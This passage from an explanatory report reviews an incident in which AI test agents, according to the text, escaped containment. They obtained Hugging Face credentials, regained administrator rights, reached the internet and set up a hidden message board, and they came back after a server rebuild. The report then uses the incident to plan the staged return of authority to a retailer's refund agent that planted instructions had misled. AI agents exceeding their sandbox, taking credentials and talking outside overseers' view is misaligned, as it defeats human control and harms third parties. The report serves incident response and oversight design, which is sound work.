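| 6 July | A rebuilt server comes online with the known flaw blocked, and OpenAI reports the flaw to the software's maker |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and find a new way to exchange messages |
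| 19 July | Another alert arrives. Responders begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace credentials that the agents had obtained, and learns that it has already replaced two of them |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is earlier and draws on a talk by OpenAI, puts the first revocation on 4 July. The technical report is more exact. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible from the reply on 20 July and from matching details in the two companies' investigations.

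Much of the work on 5 and 6 July was sound. Responders kept the evidence, closed the known route to administrator rights, and stopped giving new runs a shared credential. Rebuilding the server also deleted the agents' messages, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a side effect. The response leaders didn't understand how significant the messages were, although in late May another team had seen some of them and some unauthorised internet access.

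The rebuild left other causes in place. In its two accounts, OpenAI does not mention changing the model or its tasks before testing resumed. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board. The agents therefore returned to the same apparently impossible tasks and could search a different server for a way out.

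In its accounts, OpenAI also describes no test, before the restart, of whether agents could still exchange messages or reach the internet by another route. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but this is weak evidence that the agents were contained, because three attempts in a row would fail about 30 per cent of the time even if each had a one-in-three chance of success. The first successful attempt came 47 hours after the rebuild. A better test would have been to give the same model the same unsolved tasks on a copy of the new server that was physically disconnected from every other network.

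A rebuild has to cover whatever agents leave behind. In a later failure, on 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator rights by using material that earlier agents had left on the server. The retailer should likewise search its shared storage for keys and instructions left by the refund agent.

There is little evidence about the restart from outside OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the decision to let the June run continue and the rebuild of 5 and 6 July.

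OpenAI says its response plan has since been given clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the June run if it had applied to that alert, because the alert was genuine. But in the September incident, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the rule, a run continued for two and a half hours after its alert. A written rule is not enough, so the retailer should also rehearse its own rule.

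OpenAI's changes to its restart process look stronger. After the July attack, it let models resume one kind of work at a time, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review. The test involved in the attack remained suspended, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests needed separate clearance. In late August, the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

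### Returning authority in stages

The retailer can also return the refund agent's authority gradually, with the gateway enforcing the limits at each stage:

| Stage | What the agent does | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Handles the recorded failure and variants of it, with substitute tools | Any false refund, which sends staff back to looking for the cause |
| Shadow running | Receives copies of live requests and proposes refunds, while clerks do the real work | A proposed refund that the customer isn't owed |
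| Read-only | Tells customers where their refunds stand | A wrong answer about money, or an attempt to make a payment |
| Human approval | Prepares refunds for a clerk to approve | A refund that the clerk rejects as false |
| Small share | Pays 5 per cent of refunds alone | A false refund or note, or a payment that the gateway refuses |
| Full authority | Pays all refunds under the new gateway rule | Any of the same signs, or an open circuit breaker |

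A fix may work only on the exact message that caused the incident, so staff also need to test variants. They can reword the outside email, change its sender, or put the same claim in an order note. The agent failed 85 per cent of the time with the original note, so a few runs are enough to show that a fix works. If the fix did nothing, the chance of five clean runs in a row would be less than one in 10,000.

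Shadow running uses real requests without putting money at risk. At two requests a minute, staff can compare 2,880 of the agent's proposals with the clerks' decisions each day. If they disagree on 4 per cent, someone has to review about 115 cases a day, and the clerks will be wrong in some of them. The agent never sees the results of its proposals, so staff can't use this stage to learn how it would respond to a failed payment or a customer's angry reply.

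When a human must approve each refund, the agent sees real results, but a single clerk has only 30 seconds per refund and may start approving everything. The retailer can check for this by adding false refunds to the queue. If the clerk approves two of 20 false refunds, the clerk is probably also missing about a tenth of the agent's errors.

A payment that the gateway refuses should still count against the agent, even though it costs nothing. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and they note that near-misses may reveal weaknesses in controls. When the gateway refuses a false refund, the retailer learns that the gateway rule works and that the agent still has a fault.

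Software can move the agent back a stage automatically, but only the person who signed off on its return should move it forward. Moving it back one stage is enough for a small error that staff understand. If they can't explain the error, or it resembles the original incident, the agent should go back into quarantine.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each request the agent handles counts as one run, and the agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, independently each time. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Staff can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

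(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, staff therefore need about 3,000 clean runs. At 5 per cent of the normal load, the agent handles 144 requests a day, so this takes 21 days.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 5 per cent of load | Time at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
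| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 21 days | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 208 days | 10 days |

Keeping the clerks on the other 95 per cent of requests for 21 days would cost about $86,000. Giving the agent a small share of requests limits how many failures can build up before someone notices, though the number to expect in 3,000 runs stays the same. If staff check the payments once a day, the agent handles 144 requests between checks at 5 per cent of load and 2,880 at full load. The retailer could start with 300 runs at 5 per cent and, if they are clean, do the other 2,700 at 25 per cent with more frequent checks. That would take about six days and cut the cost of the clerks to about $21,000.

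Whether 1 in 1,000 is strict enough depends on what a failure costs. At full load, that rate would mean about three failures a day. If each were a single false refund, the retailer would lose $115 a day, much less than it pays the clerks. Even at 1 in 100, it would lose about $1,150 a day, still less than the clerks' wages. But if each failure repeated the original $12,000 incident, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would lose the retailer almost $35,000 a day. To bring that below the clerks' wages, the rate would have to be under 1 in 8,000. Showing that would take 24,000 clean runs, or 167 days at 5 per cent of load.

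The retailer can do much better by limiting the damage from each failure. If a circuit breaker opens after five false refunds and stays open until a person resets it, each recurrence of the failure costs $200, so three in a day cost about $600. Clean runs are good evidence about small, frequent errors, but rare, expensive errors need a control that limits the loss.

The calculation also depends on what staff count as a failure. In the six days between reading the outside email and paying its first false refund, the old agent handled about 17,000 requests. If staff had judged it only by its payments, it would have passed several 3,000-run tests in a row. But it also wrote 40 false notes in that time, about one for every 430 requests. If staff had counted those as failures, and the notes were spread evenly, the agent would have had about one chance in 1,000 of passing a single test.

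Staff also have to find any failures. If their checks catch 80 per cent of them, staff need 3,750 apparently clean runs instead of 3,000. The requests must be a random sample, because a record built on simple requests is weak evidence about difficult ones. If anyone changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the count starts again.

A strict test will also reject some good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs is twice as reliable as the retailer requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The retailer could extend the test to about 4,700 runs and allow one failure, provided that staff understand the failure and it caused little harm. It should choose this rule before the test starts, because otherwise staff may keep extending the test until the result looks acceptable.

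### Why simulated runs prove less

The retailer could finish 3,000 simulated runs in an hour by running 50 at a time for a minute each, but that hour may not replace the 21 days because the runs may not be independent. If staff repeat 20 recorded requests 150 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the request, they have tested something closer to 20 cases than 3,000. Twenty cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

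The test environment can also change how often an agent fails. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt. The production setup was safer in that case, but it could be riskier for another agent. The retailer should therefore test the refund agent with exactly the harness and instructions it will use in service. Even then, the substitute tools may be more reliable than the real ones, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

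Simulation is still better for testing dangerous cases that rarely occur. If an outsider sends the retailer one message a month with planted instructions, three weeks of live work may not include any. In a test environment, staff can try hundreds of different messages like this in an afternoon. They should repeat those tests whenever the model changes, even after the agent has regained full authority.
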